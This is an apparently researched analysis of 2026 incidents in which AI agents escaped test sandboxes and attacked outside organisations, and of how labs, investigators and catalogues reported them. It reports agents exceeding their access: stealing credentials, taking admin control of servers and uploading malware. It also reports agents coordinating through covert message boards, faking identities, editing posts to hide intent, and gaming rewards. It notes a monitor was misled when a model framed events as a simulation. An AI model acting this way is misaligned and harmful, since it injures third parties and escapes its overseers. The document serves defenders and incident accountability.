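Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Axios quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the effort a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think Sol had deceived them, but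 they had no way to confirm it.

Some findings depend on Sol's judgement more than others. When Sol matches a message to a transcript, a person can open the transcript and check the match. The claim that agents very rarely tried to deceive humans is much harder to check, because it depends on Sol noticing deception and labelling it as such. It is also the conclusion a sympathetic reader would be most likely to reach by mistake. The finding that agents often knew the attack was outside their task is more reliable, since Sol's bias would have tended to hide it.

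METR believes that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Future investigators could reduce such errors by giving the same transcripts to another developer's model and reading the relevant passages themselves wherever the two models' results differ.

### What the agreement left out

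The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. These were probably the most useful subjects for defenders elsewhere, because other companies will have to decide whether to copy OpenAI's repairs. A later exercise covered part of the gap. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

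OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Platformer pointed out that this excluded the following six days, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In practice, nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

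OpenAI also limited METR to publishing thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, citing intellectual property. The rest appear as paraphrases. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, so METR still gave readers far more than OpenAI did.

Outside investigators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to have investigators work on the lab's premises, as OpenAI did, but it doesn't justify excluding the lab's safeguards from the investigation.

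### Should investigators need an invitation?

In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Fortune also called for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

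When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air accident, it involves the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows the aircraft, but the Board decides what to examine, can subpoena evidence and writes the report. OpenAI, by contrast, set the limits of the investigation into itself and could redact the report. Those limits were probably a bigger problem than the power to redact, because the investigators could not report on matters they had not been allowed to study.

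The comparison is weaker for detecting incidents, because a plane crash is hard to hide but an agent can leave its sandbox without anyone outside the lab noticing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses, so that investigators can look for patterns as well as study single cases. A regulator that could demand evidence would still need labs to report incidents.

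In a footnote about its independence, METR says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The concern is reasonable, because the investigators had no legal right of access and OpenAI could have refused them. It had also given them more time and data than it first promised, which a company fighting a subpoena might not do. But the footnote is also the best evidence for the critics' case, because in it the investigators admit that the need for future invitations influenced how they wrote about the company. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. An investigator with legal powers would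 not face that pressure. Cotra herself told Axios that the industry needs uniformly enforced "rules of the road."

Some US senators have sought more information. According to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Richard Blumenthal had sent Altman a separate letter on 9 September. Capitol Releases carries a text with the same 24 September deadline as Blumenthal's letter. It accuses OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asks whether the company restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

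### METR's proposal and the Anthropic agreement

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own plan for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan, under which AI companies would keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents act against human intentions. They would open the most serious ones to independent researchers, who would lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against human intentions, with the help of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

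A root-cause investigation would try to establish what in an agent's training produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board |
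| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Nothing |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The answers to the training questions affect how long a defender's repair will last. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes. If she is right, a detection rule or a patched server helps only temporarily, and other companies need to know whether the next model tends to behave the same way.

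Anthropic has offered terms much closer to the proposal. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, described a plan for METR to independently review Anthropic's test incidents. Anthropic later announced a signed agreement that lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

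Having to hand over its records gives a lab a reason to check them again. In August, before METR had published anything, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for it under the agreement when they noticed a set that their original search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident.

METR has taken longer to publish its own conclusions. As of 23 November, its list of publications included a test of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no report on the four incidents.

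## What does a lab's own report miss or leave out?

A lab's report can be incomplete for four reasons. The lab may not have noticed an event at the time, it may have missed the event when it searched its records later, it may know about the event but have chosen not to publish it, or the evidence may be on someone else's computers. These gaps need different remedies, because a subpoena cannot produce a transcript that the lab has never found, and better monitoring inside a lab would not show what happened on a victim's server.

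### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's agents had been misusing its Artifactory package server for two months before they broke into Hugging Face. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet with material from Google Drive. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own.

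| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and began leaving one another notes | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; used leaked Hugging Face tokens through a separate web cache | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
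| 26 June | Used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network for services they could reach | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | An alert, after which responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline |

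Even this list probably starts too late. According to a timeline at the end of OpenAI's report, agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, 18 days before the main account begins.

On 27 June, the responders worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. They could have explained the signs of hacking as a normal result of a hacking test, but the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not part of the test, and had been administrators of the package server since the previous evening.

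OpenAI writes that when it rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had built a new message board.

Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, argued in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add the monitoring needed to catch them doing it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did remove a password that all the agents shared, block the vulnerable parts of the server and limit the requests agents could make. These measures addressed the methods the agents had already used, but would not have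 alerted anyone if the agents found a new one.

The delay also affected people outside OpenAI. Agents first used an Artifactory flaw to reach the internet on 26 May, but OpenAI did not report a flaw to JFrog until 6 July. JFrog's other customers were running the same software during those 41 days. Also on 26 May, agents found six leaked Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and a relay for their web traffic on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in. But if OpenAI had told Hugging Face in May, Hugging Face might have looked for other leaked tokens, including the 14 that agents found in July.

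Only OpenAI could have disclosed these warnings. Hugging Face may have logged the requests in May, but they carried valid tokens belonging to real users, and nothing obvious showed that a lab's agents had sent them. The rest of the evidence was on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, since the account is embarrassing and no outsider could have forced disclosure by producing a log. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes a firmer version of OpenAI's statement, with "should" instead of "could".

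Other warnings were in records that nobody had read for this purpose. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning in millions of past training and test runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent, for instance, received a good score after finding a way to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate. A tool that monitors for network scans would not have detected this pattern, because detecting it requires someone to read the agents' reasoning and compare runs over time.

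### The intrusion Anthropic's search missed

In its first search, by contrast, Anthropic was deliberately looking for incidents that nobody had noticed. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three intrusions among the 141,006 test runs. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The speed helped the victims but made the search less thorough. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed the transcripts that its staff came across while preparing material for METR.

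The fourth intrusion dated from January 2026, although Anthropic had written in July that the earliest incidents dated from April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its assigned target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping. It then found the open internet connection, entered an outside organisation's system, and used a password stored there to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of its computing allowance.

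Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, but how many less severe incidents it found is unclear.

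The second search is much better evidence than the first, though Anthropic's own experiments show a weakness in it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. They would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. The second search did find that incident, so Claude does not always make this mistake. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, and finding them again shows little about the chance of finding one that nobody knew about. A stronger check would be to hide invented intrusions among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

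All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, the security company Irregular. That makes it somewhat easier to believe there are few others, since the cause was a fault in Irregular's test environments rather than something that could happen anywhere.

Anthropic also had to revise its interpretation of the incidents. In July it was somewhat reassured that its newest model, which had attacked a real company, stopped on its own after identifying the company as real. Anthropic has since re-run the model from earlier points in the same transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of those runs, so the original stop may have been luck. The July report described the model's actions accurately, but a single transcript could not show how often the model would stop.

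### The package outsiders had already caught

People outside Anthropic found its malicious Python package before Anthropic did. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, identifies it as `mlflow-ui`, which posed as part of MLflow, a popular machine-learning tool. The entry, from a contributor who uses the name kam193, is dated 18 July, five days before Anthropic started its search and twelve days before it published its report. Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanner, supplied two more records on 28 July.

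The people who saw the malware at the time did not know that an AI model had uploaded it. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, explains how outsiders made the connection. Someone called Boyd wrote a document, apparently in early August, suggesting that `mlflow-ui` was the package in Anthropic's report, and he mentioned it in an online group on 6 September. Anthropic had not named the package, but it had written that the package was online for about an hour and that 15 systems ran it, so Hakan could check Boyd's suggestion against public download statistics. These showed 19 installations of `mlflow-ui` through Python's standard installer on 18 July, compared with more than 778,000 downloads of the real MLflow package that day.

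The figures of 15 and 19 are compatible, because a computer can download a package twice or fail to run it. But Anthropic's figure of "roughly one hour" online is probably too long, unless Anthropic was counting something other than the time until quarantine. PyPI's public change log shows that the project was created at 11:27 UTC, and Hakan found that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. The OSV entry's time of 11:43 fits that account well. Given this discrepancy, a company checking its old logs would do best to search the whole day.

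Anthropic credited PyPI's security systems with removing the package automatically, but *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), from the Austrian outlet Heute, reported that a security expert from Vienna had found the malware and warned others. Both accounts can be right. In a post about an unrelated attack, PyPI (2026) explained that reports from certain people carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. If that happened in July, Anthropic's account left out the volunteer whose report triggered the quarantine, probably because Anthropic could see that the package had disappeared but not why.

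The outsiders also gave defenders better technical information. Anthropic's July report described a "booby-trapped" package that stole credentials. According to Amazon Inspector's record, the package ran its code both when installed and when loaded by another program, copied every environment variable on the machine, and downloaded a second program. A company can check its logs for the seven web addresses that OSV now lists. But only Anthropic could explain why the malware existed and how its author had spent hours trying to get a phone number and an email address. OSV added its note linking the package to Anthropic's agent on 9 September.

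Anthropic also had to guess about its victims. It wrote that it "believed" the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which the company itself would know. In another incident, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. Anthropic has a transcript of the scan, but only the owners of those systems could say whether it did any harm or anyone noticed. They have no particular reason to check without a published address or time to look for.

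### What labs decide not to publish

Labs have good reasons to leave some victims unnamed. The organisations Claude broke into had done nothing to invite it, and naming them could attract other attackers while they were still making repairs. But when a lab describes a victim without naming it, suspicion can fall on others. Anthropic mentioned "a real security company" that routinely scans Python packages. The next day one such company, StepSecurity, published *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026), in which its co-founder Varun Sharma wrote that StepSecurity was not the victim and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Companies without the contacts to get written confirmation could have offered only their own word.

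Withholding the name of the package is much harder to justify. Naming it would have let any company search its installation records on 30 July, and would have told attackers nothing new, because PyPI had already removed the package and the OSV entry was public. The harm was probably small, since security tools that use OSV could already recognise the package, but a reader of Anthropic's report had no way to know that the entry existed. Anthropic had also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript within a week, but released the transcript, which was 1,022 pages long by Hakan's count, only with its second report, after the end of August.

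OpenAI's report sometimes omits details that would help defenders while including others that don't. Its timeline names two administrator accounts that the agents created on OpenAI's own server, so no other company will find them in its logs. Yet it doesn't name the screenshot website or the web-testing service through which agents sent their requests, even though other attackers could use the same services to disguise their traffic. Defenders can still learn that the agents had a screenshot service open a page containing hidden code and then read the stolen data from the resulting image, but they must guess which services to search for.

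A lab's commercial interest is easiest to see in how it explains an incident. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks in ExploitGym, very persistent models and the messages agents sent one another. However, its own account of May describes similar behaviour in agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, with no hacking test involved. The contributing factors were evidently not rare, even if this combination of them may have been.

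OpenAI also reassures customers that its commercial products have safeguards the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That may well be true, but OpenAI created the test for these experiments after the incident, and outsiders would need that test and the models to check the result. This claim helps OpenAI's sales more than any other part of the report, so it deserves less weight than the admissions.

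In July, Anthropic similarly listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and said its own were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It later withdrew much of this account and described reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in its models.

For ordinary defenders, the most serious omission may be practical advice. Jessica Hebenstreit, another member of IANS's faculty, complained that OpenAI told defenders to learn from the incident but did not "describe what defenders can do". Her complaint is slightly unfair, since OpenAI recommends using several overlapping controls and constantly testing them with a company's own AI agents. But OpenAI does not suggest any logs to collect or thresholds for alerts, so other firms had to work those out.

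### Why lawyers direct investigations

OpenAI's report lists outside lawyers among its key partners in the response, along with "third-party experts retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike". The wording has a legal purpose. In the United States, a company can often keep communications with its lawyers and work done to prepare for a lawsuit out of court. If the lawyers hire the technical investigators, the company has a better chance of protecting the investigators' findings too.

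Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 specialists in incident response, law and insurance for *Lessons Lost*, a 2023 USENIX Security paper. They found that lawyers who direct an investigation often slow it down with extra contractual and communication steps, advise investigators not to write down recommended fixes or produce a formal report, and restrict access to any documents that exist. The lawyers do this to protect their client, because a document that explains exactly what a company should have fixed also helps someone suing it, but it deprives other defenders of the document they would most like to read.

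The study concerns ordinary breaches, in which insurers often choose the lawyers and investigators, so it can't show what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI produced a detailed report that includes planned repairs, but readers don't get CrowdStrike's own account, so they have to trust OpenAI's summary of what CrowdStrike concluded. The investigation by METR and Redwood had a restricted scope, but it was more useful in this respect because the investigators published under their own names.

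OpenAI's lawyers had reason to be careful, because by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records of the breach, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general also issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

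In September, a month after OpenAI published its early warnings, a public interest law group sued it in a California court. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to control hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Whatever the court decides, the next lab with a record like that of 27 June will know that publishing it can help an opponent. The suit may also bring out documents that OpenAI would never have published, but courts work slowly, and attackers and software will both have changed by the time such documents appear.

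### How the UK institute reported on itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July. AISI doesn't sell models, so its report is a useful comparison with the labs' reports. *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

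In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

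AISI's figures let readers compare the models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. This means Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), though the numbers are small and the conditions were unusual. Anthropic's much lower rate, three incidents in 141,006 runs, can't be used for the same kind of comparison because most of those runs may never have offered Claude a way onto the internet.

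AISI also admits its mistakes. It had misconfigured some instructions, which made the task falsely appear to agents to be unsolvable by permitted means. It had approved open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July only because a general security tool detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour. OpenAI's responders had also traced their 27 June alert to a test, but let the test continue.

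AISI's report still has some of the faults of a lab's. AISI calls the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is generous, because it found the behaviour by accident after three days. Its public summary doesn't name the open-source project, so users of that project can't tell that someone tried to tamper with it. AISI also depends on labs for access to models without their usual filters, and it stresses that the public cannot use the models in this form. But AISI names both companies' models and says which one behaved worse, and a lab has little incentive to publish that about itself.

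AISI's findings also fill a gap in Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that in its four incidents, Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. It said that it was not covering the AISI incident. In that incident, one agent disguised its past actions, and another left public messages offering to work with agents on the same task, some of which later used the accounts and files it had left. AISI attributes most of the misconduct to Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement is accurate for the incidents it studied, but a defender who read only that report would underestimate what the same model had done elsewhere.

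### What laws and auditors add

State laws are beginning to require labs to report some incidents, but mostly to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke this and requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could plausibly argue that the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside the definition, and the case for reporting OpenAI's warnings in May and June would be even weaker.

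Defenders will see little of what labs do report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. That information may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it won't include package names or addresses that defenders could search for. The law's protection for whistleblowers might do more to bring out early warnings, because some staff at OpenAI had noticed the message board long before its leaders understood it. The Office must also accept reports from the public, so victims can report an incident that a lab has missed.

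New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but slow reporting was not the main problem in July. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three cases, which is too slow for a 72-hour limit but well within California's 15 days. Neither deadline would have revealed Anthropic's fourth incident, which was six months old by then, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

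An auditor could help discover incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who checked what had happened to a sample of security alerts might have found the one from 27 June, and could also have asked why a finding by the responders never reached the leaders. But an annual audit would probably have come too late to prevent the July attack, and an auditor who samples a few records can easily miss a rare intrusion among millions of transcripts.

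The federal government has a faster but voluntary scheme. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to measure against. A promise to hire an auditor also does not oblige a company to publish the findings. If only the companies and the government see the results, they may lead to safer tests, but security teams elsewhere will still depend on what the lab, its victims and volunteers like kam193 choose to make public.

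## How do findings and mistakes enter the common record?

Most defenders will learn about the incidents in Anthropic's espionage report and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion later, from a technique catalogue, an incident database or a security company's blog. Few will read either document in full. These secondary records make incidents much easier to find, but they seldom add evidence, and mistakes persist in them as easily as facts do.

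### What MITRE took from Anthropic's report

MITRE gave the espionage operation a permanent identifier, C0062, in version 19 of ATT&CK. MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History* dates that version to 28 April 2026, more than five months after Anthropic published. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) for the campaign and describes in a sentence how the attackers used each one.

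| Part of the attack | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the targets | 5 | Mapping a target's whole network (T1590.004) |
| Preparing tools and servers | 4 | Getting access to Claude Code (T1588.007) |
| Getting in and staying in | 2 | Creating a hidden local account (T1136.001) |
| Finding and using credentials | 3 | Taking certificates from configuration files (T1552.001) |
| Exploring the network | 6 | Looking for powerful database accounts (T1087) |
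| Collecting and removing data | 5 | Storing stolen data in text files before removal (T1074.001) |
| Writing up the work | 1 | Documenting each stage automatically (T1683) |

Some of these entries give defenders something specific to look for, such as a local account that nobody remembers creating. Others describe activity that victims can't see, such as the attackers signing up for Claude Code. The entry on stored data could belong to either group, because MITRE writes only that the files were "on local systems", which may mean the victims' computers or the attackers' own.

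MITRE seems to have mislabeled the group's servers. It files them under T1584.004, which covers servers that attackers hijack from someone else, but it describes the group only as operating "dedicated penetration testing servers". T1583.004, which covers servers that attackers buy or rent, fits better. A reader who trusts the label could conclude that the group had also broken into an unknown company to get its servers.

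MITRE's record of the espionage campaign cites only Anthropic, so it is not a second independent source. In the machine-readable version of MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, all 26 technique entries cite the same document, Anthropic's November 2025 report. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research partnership with industry, shows two references for the campaign as a whole. Both are by Anthropic and have the same title, so they are apparently the full report and the web page that announced it.

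The same release includes a much better supported campaign, the attacks that wiped computers at Polish energy companies in December 2025. MITRE cites Poland's national incident response team and two security firms, Dragos and ESET. It also records that some investigators link the attacks to a group in the FSB and others to a group in Russia's military intelligence service. Readers can't compare investigators' conclusions this way for C0062, because only one investigator has published evidence.

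The catalogue also changes slowly. MITRE normally releases a major version each April and October, and minor versions mostly fix typos and data errors. In June, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic counted 30 techniques in the campaign, while MITRE listed 26. The two lists can't match exactly because Anthropic used version 18, which did not yet include the entry for generating content. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the next major version, released on 13 October, brought the number of campaigns to 61 and added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

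### What can a defender search for elsewhere?

ATT&CK covers attacks on computers in general. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, such as planting hidden instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor record harm involving AI, most of it unrelated to hacking.

| Record | Where entries come from | What a defender can look up | Main weakness for a defender |
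|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Published reports | Techniques, groups, campaigns, software | Only as good as the reports it cites |
| ATLAS | MITRE and outside contributors | Techniques against AI systems, countermeasures, case studies | Less useful when AI is the attacker's tool and not the target |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions | Incidents, and types of harm or failure where someone has labelled them | No set of labels covers every incident |
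| OECD monitor | News articles | Industry, type of harm, who was affected | No techniques or indicators |

Of the other three, ATLAS is the closest to what a security team needs. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) announced in May that it had made proposing techniques, countermeasures and case studies easier for outsiders, but contributing still takes effort. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and counted 53 fields on the ATLAS form, 15 of them compulsory. The AI Incident Database form has 19 fields and the OECD form has 29, and each requires only seven. A long form probably improves the record of each incident but reduces the number of incidents recorded.

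The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as actual harm, so it can include events like the malicious code that an open-source maintainer rejected during the AISI test. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that it hosts several competing sets of labels and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A search by type of technical failure will therefore miss unlabelled incidents.

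A security team would find little in a typical OECD entry. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, for example, covers Claude's intrusions into real companies in a short AI-generated summary. It gives the industry as digital security, the affected group as business, and the harm as economic and reputational. It lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although Claude was attacking systems. It also lists only three organisations and a period from April to July, which leaves out the fourth intrusion, in January.

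Labels like these help show which industries AI incidents affect, but the totals depend on how incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for when repeated failures count as one incident or many. For example, the OECD recorded Claude's break-ins at three organisations as a single entry, while Anthropic counts each one separately.

### Nine addresses without a source

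A week after Anthropic's espionage report, an analyst at the IT services company ProArch published *AI-Driven Espionage Unleashed* (Goswami, 2025). It listed four domains and five IP addresses as indicators of compromise for GTG-1002 and advised readers to block them. Anthropic had not published such a list.

He gave no source. The addresses can't have come from Anthropic's public report, which contains none. ProArch could have received them from Anthropic, which shared indicators privately, or found them in a customer's logs. Readers can't tell whether either happened or whether the addresses are connected to the group.

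Other details in the post are reasons for caution. The domain names describe their supposed purposes unusually well for a group trying to stay hidden, and one contains "recon-service". Goswami lists "db", "json" and "log" as file artifacts, but these are file endings found on almost every computer. He also writes that the group carried out end-to-end intrusions at more than 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successes among about 30 targets. None of this proves that the addresses are false.

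Bad indicators can mislead a company whether or not they match anything. A match could start an expensive hunt for Chinese spies over an address that belongs to an ordinary customer of a hosting company. If nothing matches, the company might conclude that GTG-1002 never attacked it, a question Anthropic's report left open. A careful team would ask ProArch where its list came from and check registration records to see whether the domains existed in September 2025. Blocking the indicators before then could do harm, though searching old logs for them would do little.

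### How claims get firmer and dates drift

Hedges tend to disappear when claims are copied. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and MITRE weakened this to a "likely China nexus" actor. Hermes Codex, a website that analysed version 19, then credited MITRE with documenting a "PRC-directed cluster". That wording is at least as firm as Anthropic's and appears to have MITRE's authority, but MITRE's entry, C0062, contains only the hedged version.

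MITRE's own description of operations "at approximately 30 entities" could cause another mistake, because a reader could take it to mean 30 successful break-ins. Some short news reports were clearer. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* distinguished the 30 targets from the "several validated breaches".

Writeups can also get dates wrong. *The Sandbox That Didn't Hold*, an analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion by the security company Thrive, dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 20 July, OpenAI's to 22 July and JFrog's to 28 July. The companies published on 16, 21 and 27 July, respectively. Time zones might explain a difference of one day, but not of four. Hugging Face's first notice advised users to replace their access tokens, so someone using Thrive's date to judge how quickly a customer reacted would underestimate the delay by four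 days.

Thrive also guesses which of JFrog's eight newly published flaws the agents used at each stage, and presents all eight as part of the escape. It concludes that switching off anonymous access to Artifactory "breaks" the chain. That is good practice, but OpenAI's August report describes agents using a shared login in May and June, and an agent that can log in doesn't need anonymous access. Thrive rightly labels much of its reconstruction as likely, but doesn't qualify its advice to administrators in the same way.

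Some accounts only seem to disagree. Three articles could date the takeover of OpenAI's package server to May, June and July, and all be right. According to breached.company, a site that covers security breaches, the agents made the server send web requests for them in May, became its administrators in June, and found a new way to use it after OpenAI rebuilt it in July. Readers can use OpenAI's timeline to reconcile the dates if they replace "took over" with what the agents did.

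The breached.company article corrects the site's July coverage, which had described one agent working over a single weekend. It puts each correction under its own heading, so readers of the earlier version can see what changed.

A respected organisation's name can also suggest that a document was checked more thoroughly than it was. The OECD warns readers not to present its monitor's contents as the organisation's official views. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published AI-assisted notes with a warning that they lack official review. These notes can still help readers find documents, but a citation that gives only the organisation's name omits the warning.

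### A short check

These mistakes differed, but a defender can catch most of them the same way before blocking an address or repeating a claim.

1. **Find the original.** For each claim, look for the document by whoever held the evidence: Hugging Face for its own servers, JFrog for its code, OpenAI for what its agents wrote. If the trail stops at an article that gives no source, as with ProArch's addresses, treat the claim as a lead.
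2. **Count independent sources, not articles.** Ask who saw the evidence for this particular claim. Ten articles based on Anthropic's report are still one source.
3. **Look for dated corrections.** Read the newest version of the original and check whether the article came out before it.

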